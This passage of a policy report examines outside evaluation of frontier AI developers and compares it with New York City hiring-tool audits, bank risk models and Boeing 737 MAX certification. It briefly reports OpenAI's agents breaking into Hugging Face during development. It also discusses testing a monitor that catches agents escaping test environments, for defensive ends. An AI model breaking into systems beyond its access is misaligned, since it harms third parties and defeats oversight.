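He also objects that AEF-1 bars evaluators controlled by the developer under review but not those controlled by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds, but would not stop it from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Medical guideline panels are stricter. Two American heart associations let a panel member with links to a competing manufacturer join the discussion, but not vote on the recommendations affected.

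The forum could close these gaps by adding a few questions. Bak-Coleman's point about future access is harder to answer. He imagines an evaluator who writes a favourable report because he worries that a critical one would lose him his next invitation. No disclosure form can remove this motive, because nearly every evaluator hopes to be invited back. The effect could also be too slight for the evaluator to notice, such as describing a borderline risk as "low" when "moderate" would fit equally well.

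Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months after METR published a critical review, which counts somewhat against this worry. But that is one evaluator and one company, under close public attention. If a developer quietly stopped inviting a little-known evaluator, there would be no public record of it.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce the pressure but not remove it. A developer covered by the assessment rules would have to give its IVO access, so an evaluator could no longer lose access mid-job for being critical. But the developer could still hire a different IVO next time. Having the Under Secretary assign IVOs to developers would address Bak-Coleman's concern more directly.

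### Turning access into evidence

Much of the debate in the autumn of 2026 was about how much evaluators should see. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. Until recently, they usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research points out that some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while a company is using a model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Testing the finished model could not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because the break-in happened during development.

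This is a strong argument that access is necessary. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that access is not sufficient, and the article asks how to ensure that evaluators' work inside companies produces useful results.

OpenAI let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with great technical expertise, examine GPT-5.5 before release. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test whether the final version of the safeguards worked. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards in the released version worked. Transformer adds that OpenAI had no duty to listen to the institute.

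An evaluator who has access to a developer's systems still needs to test the developer's claims before reaching a verdict. Suppose a developer claims that its monitoring system catches AI agents that try to break out of their test environment. An evaluator working in the building can read the system's design documents and interview the engineers, and may be impressed, but this does not measure how often the system works. To measure that, the evaluator could stage 100 escape attempts without warning the monitoring team.

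If the system caught 70 of them, the evaluator would have evidence that it catches between 60% and 80% of attempts like these. That would not establish whether the rate is good enough. If the developer's policy calls for "reasonably effective" monitoring, the evaluator can either accept the developer's view of what is reasonable or apply its own limit. More access would not settle this, since the evaluator already knows how well the system works.

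Access helps an evaluator design a better test, because someone who knows the monitoring system can stage the attempts it is most likely to miss. But *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that embedding evaluators on the companies' terms could make evaluation serve mainly the developers' purposes. An evaluator who spends months among a company's engineers may gradually adopt their questions, which are usually about how to improve the product rather than whether to release it.

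### Whether companies act on the findings

Outside evaluation reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt so far to find out whether companies do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then searched for public evidence of a response to their findings.

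| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with no specific, proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |

A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say that the finding had prompted it. Only 25 of the 179 findings received such a response.

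Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) and that only one of those cases involved binding action.

A finding counted as adverse only if it concerned something that could be a credible safety hazard according to the developers' own published frameworks. A company therefore cannot easily dismiss these findings as trivial. But the count also depends on which hazards the developers chose to list. A finding about persuasion, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025, might be left out unless another company's framework covered it.

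The 86% may overstate the share of findings that companies ignored because, as with the 2023 White House commitments, a company may have acted without saying so. It may also have announced a new safeguard without crediting the outsider who showed the need for it, or the problem may have disappeared when a new model replaced the old one. Some findings may have been wrong, in which case doing nothing was the right response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. The public record is equally consistent with much higher and much lower figures.

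The record also cannot show whether the 25 documented responses worked. A company can announce a new safeguard that fails, and nobody will know until an evaluator tests the model again.

The study is therefore better evidence about accountability than about safety. Casper and his co-authors cautiously conclude that there is limited public evidence of developers responding consistently in a way outsiders can trace and verify.

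The researchers also compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend borrowing formal procedures for getting access, requiring the company to respond, making it fix the problem, verifying the repair and following up later. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration, for example, give a drug manufacturer a written list of the problems they saw in its factory, and the agency normally expects a written reply within 15 business days. An AI evaluator can publish a list of problems but usually can't require a reply.

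The FRONTIER Act would create part of such a process. After each IVO report, the developer would have 14 days to state in writing what it had done or planned to do about the recommended corrections. The IVO would have another seven days to say whether that was enough, and the Under Secretary would receive a summary. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the IVO's report, but the bill's verification rules do not require it to publish its reply. A researcher who repeated the Belfer Center's study under this law could read more about what the assessors found, but might still be unable to tell what the companies did about it.

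## New York City's bias audits for hiring tools

New York City's rules specify the test that auditors must run, while most proposals for outside evaluation leave that choice to the evaluator or a future agency. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has measured within the past year how its results differ by applicants' sex and race. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants that it uses the software. It cannot switch to a more flattering metric, as the imaginary employer Cedar could under the NIST framework.

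### What the auditor calculates

The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the calculation. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the tool selects 60 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, and the impact ratio for women is 20 ÷ 30, or 0.67.

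When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

The auditor calculates ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. In one of the department's examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian applicants, but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 Asian women scored above the median.

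The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer still arranges and pays for the audit, but a prescribed formula should make it harder for an auditor who favors the employer to skew the results.

### The four-fifths rule

The formula comes from federal practice on employment discrimination. In the early 1970s, a panel advising California's fair employment agency proposed treating a ratio below 80% as a warning sign. Four federal agencies adopted this *four-fifths rule* in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. They generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it.

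The tool in the example, with a ratio of 0.67, would fall below the threshold. Under the guidelines, the employer would then have to show that the tool is a valid way of choosing people for the job, but the ratio alone would not prove that the employer broke the law. The agencies can disregard a large gap in a very small sample, or act on a smaller gap that is statistically significant. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, but rejected applicants can still sue.

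New York City's Local Law 144 uses the formula but sets no pass mark, four-fifths or otherwise, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.33 complies by publishing that figure. Publication is supposed to lead applicants to avoid employers with biased tools and employers to replace those tools.

Some auditors have set their own standards for passing. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) describe one that declared whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

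### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The department's rule limits this to three cases: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The employer is the first to judge whether any of these applies.

Alder and Birch, the two employers in the NIST example, use the same software. Suppose Birch ranks applicants by the software's score alone, while Alder gives equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating. The law covers Birch. Read literally, it does not cover Alder, because the score has no more weight than the rating, unless Alder uses the score to overrule the recruiter. The law would also cover a third firm that gave the score 40% of the weight and two other criteria 30% each, even though the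 score has less weight there than at Alder.

This decision comes before the five choices that make up an assurance. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it has no prescribed test to take, and an applicant cannot see how the employer weighs the score.

### The search for published audits

*Null Compliance* describes an early attempt to find out how many employers had complied with the law. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, taking up to 30 minutes for each employer.

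| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may not apply to shops or warehouses.

A missing audit does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may have put the report where nobody can find it. It may also have paid for an audit and kept a bad result private. The researchers list seven possible explanations and call the situation *null compliance*, because an outsider cannot tell whether the absence is lawful. They could count only the employers that complied.

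Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. The law therefore changed how at least one company hired, although nobody knows whether its human recruiters are fairer than the tools.

### What the audits contain

Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in the published reports, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers also had a reason to publish only good results, since a low ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. The city's maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a company might expect a discrimination case to cost more. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients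 had paid for audits and then declined to post them.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because the reports in the 2024 study contained about 30 ratios each. Even if low ratios were rare and scattered at random, about half of those reports would contain one.

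The larger collection also shows how much discretion auditors had within a prescribed formula. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which cannot happen if the auditor divides by the highest rate. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rule also lets an auditor use test data if there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports did so. Some auditors generated fictional applicants' scores with a random number function, which will put roughly half of any large group above the median regardless of how the real tool scores applicants.

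Missing data was a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 27% of women (54 of 200), for a ratio of 0.90, and another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If those 100 were all women and the tool rejected them all, the rate for women would be 18% (54 of 300), and the ratio would fall to 0.60.

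Using this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. The figure fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. A published ratio of 0.90 may therefore be much less certain than it appears, though neither figure estimates how many tools are biased.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city also lets auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out certain time periods, as long as the published summary discloses this.

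These faults are visible because the city made employers publish figures in a common form, so outsiders could recalculate the ratios and compare employers. They cannot do this with risk tolerances under the NIST framework.

### Weak enforcement or a loose definition

The numbers may be low mainly because employers ignored a law that nobody enforced, rather than because they could decide for themselves whether it covered them. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who writes about AI in hiring, blames both in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. She says that the law "has no teeth" and that many employers avoid it by claiming some human involvement.

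The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective". State auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached the department. The department had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the department received only two complaints about these tools during the period.

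Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that sells bias audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published audits. A loose definition of scope therefore cannot explain why the department missed so many potential problems. The department had the audits and reviewed them badly.

In June 2025, Vilda Vera Mayuga, then commissioner of the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, told the City Council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for Local Law 144 (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She described its approach as "education-first". The department's *Worker Protection Metrics* lists 13 investigators in its labour office at the end of 2025 and has no separate category for the law, although another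 part of the department may handle it.

The employers that published nothing are harder to explain. The 23 that said the law did not apply to them are evidence that the loose definition is a cause, but they were few, and a company that expects no inspection can claim an exemption without much thought. Better enforcement would probably expose the weakest claims. It would do little about a company like Alder, which can show an inspector that the score has no more weight than the recruiter's rating. The loose definition and weak enforcement are probably both causes, and some employers may not use such tools at all.

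If the city demanded evidence of how employers use their tools, it would be easier to tell whether weak enforcement or the law's definition of a covered tool is the larger problem. Many new audits would point to weak enforcement, while proof that most employers are exempt would point to the definition.

The city has made only part of this test possible. Timko and Schmidt report that the department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another, promising to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. It refused to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to study why there were so few. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the law allows proactive enforcement.

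*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, as an aggressive enforcer who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has a larger budget and staff, and algorithmic decision-making was an early focus. A City Council bill from May 2026 would create an office with an online portal for complaints about AI.

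### What the impact ratio leaves out

Even a perfectly enforced audit would not show that a tool chooses good employees. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample. The federal guidelines can require evidence that a tool is valid, but the city's audit does not.

A tool can also select two groups at the same rate but wrongly reject more qualified people from one of them. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, 80 in each group are qualified, and the tool selects 60 from each, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If all 60 selected men are qualified but only 30 of the selected women are, the tool has rejected 25% of the qualified men and 63% of the qualified women.

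For scoring tools, the median is often the wrong point at which to compare groups. Suppose two groups of 500 apply, and 260 from the first and 240 from the second score above the median. The ratio of the second group's rate to the first's is 0.92. An employer that interviews only the top 100 might see 65 from the first group and 35 from the second, a ratio of 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring gaps across the whole range of scores, because employers use different cut-offs.

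The audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss age discrimination entirely. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal lawsuit over software that automatically rejected older applicants.

The required figures are not broken down by disability either. A video interview tool that marked people down for unclear speech could reject many applicants who have had a stroke without affecting its ratios for sex or race. Adding one ratio for disability would help only a little, because many applicants do not disclose their disabilities and a tool that works well for wheelchair users may work badly for deaf people. Testing the tool with people who have particular disabilities would be more informative. The city requires employers to explain how applicants can request an accommodation or another selection process, if one is available, but Local Law 144 does not require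 them to provide another process.

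## Bank risk models and the Boeing 737 MAX

Unlike New York City, which fixed the formula for its bias audits but set no pass mark, bank regulators set a pass mark and let large banks estimate the main numbers in the calculation. Aircraft regulators also set a pass mark, but let manufacturers do much of the analysis and let manufacturers' employees approve much of the work. In both industries, outsiders eventually had enough evidence to see what had gone wrong.

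### How banks came to measure their own risk

A bank's *capital* is roughly the money its shareholders have put in or left in the business. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets minimum capital standards, which take effect when its members adopt them.

The basic rule requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8% of its *risk-weighted assets*. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan by a percentage that reflects its risk and adds up the results. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, set fixed percentages. An ordinary company loan counted at 100%, so a loan of €1 million required €80,000 of capital whether the company was sound or struggling. Critics objected that this rewarded risky lending, because struggling companies paid more interest.

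The second agreement, which Germany introduced in 2007, let approved banks use their own models. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year and enters it into the Committee's formula. For a typical unsecured loan of €1 million, an estimate of 0.38% leads to a capital requirement of about €52,000, and an estimate of 0.54% to about €61,000. Under the more advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose in a default.

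A German bank had to show that it had used a risk model internally for at least three years, and supervisors examined the model before approving it. The bank then had to check the model every year against actual defaults. This process was much less circular than most AI frameworks, because the regulator chose the hazard, the formula and the pass mark, and could refuse a model.

### Different answers for the same loans

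The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) reports an exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same borrowers. The banks largely agreed on how to rank the borrowers by risk but disagreed about how risky they were. A bank that would have a capital ratio of 10% with typical estimates could report from 8% to 12%, depending on its practices. Most banks fell within a narrower range, and the Committee attributed most of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned.

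A second exercise, reported in the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), removed those real differences by having 17 banks calculate the capital they would need for the same invented portfolios of shares, bonds and other traded assets. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of their answers was 24% to 30% of the average. If the average was €100 million, banks one standard deviation from it would hold about €75 million or €125 million against identical assets.

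The Committee did not try to establish which banks were right. It also considered some variety in models desirable, because the financial system could become less stable if every bank used the same one. This is a good argument for letting banks choose their own methods, and it applies to AI developers too, since developers who all used the same test would all miss the same problems.

Comparing estimates with actual defaults is more informative. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) did this for 35 banks' loans to households and small businesses. Predicted and actual default rates were reasonably close when averaged across the banks, but the gaps at individual banks were much larger, partly because of local conditions. Some estimates that banks used in their models had no empirical support.

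### Predicted and actual defaults in Germany

Estimates can be wrong for innocent reasons. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) tests whether the capital rules themselves had affected them. German banks moved to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. For several years, the same bank's estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others.

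The researchers looked for companies that had borrowed from two banks, where only one bank's capital requirement for its loan depended on its own risk estimate. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower where they determined capital.

They also compared the estimates with actual defaults from 2008 to 2012. For loans where the estimates determined capital requirements, the 45 banks using the new system predicted an average default rate of 1.8%, but the actual annual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%. For their other loans, the same banks' predictions were accurate in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic afterwards, so the financial crisis cannot easily explain the errors.

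The errors were proportionally largest for the loans that banks rated safest. The formula is steepest there, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.

| Bank's estimated chance of default | Actual defaults compared with the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times as many | €1.90 | €6.10 |
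| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Over 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

With actual default rates, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the unsecured part of these loans, an increase of 76%.

Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements. Banks with less capital to spare gave lower risk estimates for the same company. Banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated (8.8% on average, against 7.9% for the others), which suggests they knew about the risk when they set the rates.

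Another explanation does not involve dishonesty. Suppose five banks assess a company, and the bank with the most optimistic model offers the best terms and wins the loan. The official records then contain only the most optimistic estimate. The researchers cannot rule out that this contributed, though the interest rates suggest it is not the whole explanation.

Supervisors had approved all of these models. They checked hundreds of models one at a time and did not see the interest rates. In a portfolio of 500 of the safest loans, a bank would have predicted 0.3 defaults and two or three would have occurred, which could be bad luck. Across 50,000 such loans, there would have been 30 predicted defaults and 265 actual ones. The researchers could see the pattern because they had the central bank's records for all the banks.

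They doubt that models written by supervisors would have solved the problem, since banks would have adapted their lending to those models too. They argue for simpler rules that leave banks less discretion.

### The output floor

The Basel Committee adopted a partial version of that remedy in December 2017. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) says that banks have incentives to minimise risk weights when they use their own models, and that studies had found unacceptably wide variation between banks. Banks kept their models, but an *output floor* limits how much they can gain from them. A bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure it would get using the supervisors' standard weights:

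Risk-weighted assets = the larger of (the bank's own figure) and (72.5% × the standard figure)

Suppose three banks each have standard risk-weighted assets of 100, but their own models give different figures.

| Bank | Own figure | Figure after the floor | Capital at 8% before the floor | Capital at 8% after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 72.5 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| B | 70 | 72.5 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
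| C | 80 | 80 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The floor requires Bank A to hold 45% more capital and does not affect Bank C. The regulator does not need to know whether Bank A's model contains an error.

A floor reliably limits a bank's model results only if the comparison figure comes from outside the bank. In the 2013 trading exercise, regulators had required a floor for some complex products, but banks calculated it using their own models. The floor varied from bank to bank even more than the model results it was meant to limit.

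Banks object that a floor makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. The Institute of International Finance (2016), a global association of banks, urged the Committee to keep risk sensitivity at the centre of the rules, and pointed out that banks also use capital figures to plan their business and price their deals. In the table, Bank A's loans are considerably safer than Bank B's if the models are right, but both banks need capital of 5.8. Bank A could also replace some safe loans with riskier ones that have the same standard weight and pay more interest, without changing its requirement. Critics had made the same complaint about the 1988 rules.

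This objection holds only to the extent that the models are accurate. The German evidence suggests that some of the difference between A and B would reflect optimism. *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025), a later review of the research, still favours simpler measures such as the *leverage ratio*, which compares capital with a bank's total exposures regardless of their risk.

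The Basel Committee (2025) reports that the floor was in effect in around 80% of its 27 member jurisdictions by the end of September 2025. Many are phasing it in. The EU started at 50% in 2025 and planned to reach 72.5% in 2030, with some temporary relief lasting longer. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025) reports that the UK intends to introduce most of the package on January 1, 2027.

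Support for the floor has since weakened. *Europe’s next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the United States has rejected it, although a 2010 law still requires large American banks to meet the general minimum requirements whatever their own models show. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) estimates that the full rules would raise EU banks' risk charges by an average of 8% by 2033. The EU is now considering changes, and *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most. A floor prevents each bank from choosing its own standard, but banks can still lobby the governments that set the floor.

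### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

An American manufacturer cannot sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies its design. Under *delegated certification*, the FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on the agency's behalf that the design meets the rules. Boeing pays and manages the employees who do this work at the company, and since 2009 it has organised them in a unit that the FAA oversees.

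There are serious arguments for delegation. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than anyone else. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. US passenger airlines also had an excellent safety record, with no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025.

The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could repeatedly push the nose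 down even when the plane's angle was normal.

This happened on two flights. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes after take-off (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). The crashes killed 346 people.

### Four seconds to respond

FAA guidance sets the acceptable frequency of such a failure according to its severity, and the manufacturer proposes the severity rating. A failure with "major" effects may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, one with "hazardous" effects once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one once in a billion.

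Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and correct it. The rating determined how often such a failure was allowed to occur. A sensor fault that triggered MCAS once in a million flight hours, for example, would occur ten times less often than the limit for a major failure, but a thousand times more often than the limit for a catastrophic one. Boeing also avoided the more detailed analysis that a higher rating would have required.

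FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within about four seconds. House investigators later found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS activation in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests for the rating had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the failed sensor that could cause it. In the two accidents, the failed sensor also set off several warnings, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first.

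The assumption that crews would handle the fault had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the motor that moves the tail's stabilizer, and landed safely. But a safety rating for a whole fleet depends on nearly every crew doing the same.

### What the FAA knew

In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and activate at lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that FAA flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they did not.

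In 2019, a review by aviation authorities from several countries similarly found that the FAA could not independently judge whether Boeing's certification work on MCAS was adequate, because it had learned about the system in fragments and had little involvement in assessing it.

Boeing had commercial reasons to play down MCAS. It was marketing the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without simulator training, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, describes a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and training. They decided to present it outside the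 company as part of an existing system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported possible undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

Business Jet Traveler quotes the House investigators' conclusion that Boeing "failed in its design and development of the Max" and that the FAA failed in its oversight. However, a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating, with improvements.

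In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had already told pilots how to respond to the failure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. This time the regulator had done the analysis itself, but the estimate still relied on the optimistic assumption that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the failure correctly.

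### Changes since 2020

In November 2020, the FAA let the MAX fly again after grounding it for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors and activates only once per event. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and significant changes to them. The FAA, rather than the company alone, approves each company employee who acts on the FAA's behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees can face penalties. The FAA may still delegate its review of a safety assessment for critical design features, but only after it has checked the assumptions about how people will behave. Under this rule, the FAA itself would have to check an assumption like the four seconds, on which the rating depends.

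The act has had mixed results. In February 2024, an expert group it created reported that Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit and made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a new MAX in flight because of a manufacturing fault. The FAA had taken back the final safety sign-off for each new MAX in 2019, and it returned some of this work to Boeing only in September 2025.

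### How far the comparison with AI goes

In both cases, the regulator set the standard, and the firm supplied an estimate that determined whether it met that standard. Banks estimated the chance of default, and Boeing estimated how pilots would react. AI developers make similar estimates. The provider of a hiring tool may have to estimate how many of its mistakes recruiters will catch, and a developer of frontier models may have to estimate how many people would try to misuse them. An outside limit on risk would do little good if nobody outside the company examined these estimates.

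The cases also show that access and legal power are not enough to ensure effective oversight. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Germany's bank supervisors could refuse a bank's risk model and still approved many that underestimated risk. Closeness may even weaken oversight, since Behn and colleagues' 2025 review finds that banks have less discretion when supervisors are more distant.

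In other respects, AI regulators are in a weaker position.

| | Banks | Aircraft | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of losses | Defaults on many thousands of loans | Decades of accident investigations | Some serious incidents, no catastrophe |
| Settled tests | A common formula and standard weights | Numerical limits for each level of severity | No agreed pass mark for catastrophic risks |
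| Power to refuse | Supervisors approve each model | No aircraft flies without a certificate | No approval before release under the US state laws or the EU Act |

The lack of losses makes a developer's estimates very hard to check. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% a year and the true figure is 1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely at the developer's figure and 90% likely at the true one, so a decade without one would hardly help to show which figure is right. By contrast, German researchers could compare banks' estimates with thousands of defaults.

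Common failures may be easier to check for in AI than in banking, because testers can run a chatbot a million times before its release, whereas a bank cannot stage a recession to test its risk model. A regulator could set a floor that restricts how far a developer's own result may depart from that of a standard test. Like other outside limits, this would probably work best for specialised products such as hiring tools.

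An output floor for catastrophic AI risk would be much harder to build, because there is no standard calculation to take 72.5% of. The Basel Committee faced a milder version of this problem with loans that rarely default, such as those to large companies and other banks. It decided that banks could not model some of these risks reliably, so it restricted or banned their models. Banks then had to rely more on supervisors' figures, which were crude but already existed. An AI regulator that rejected a developer's estimate would have nothing comparable to put in its place. The closest equivalent may be the computing power used in training, which California and the EU already use to decide which models their strictest rules cover. Like a bank's total assets, it is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk.
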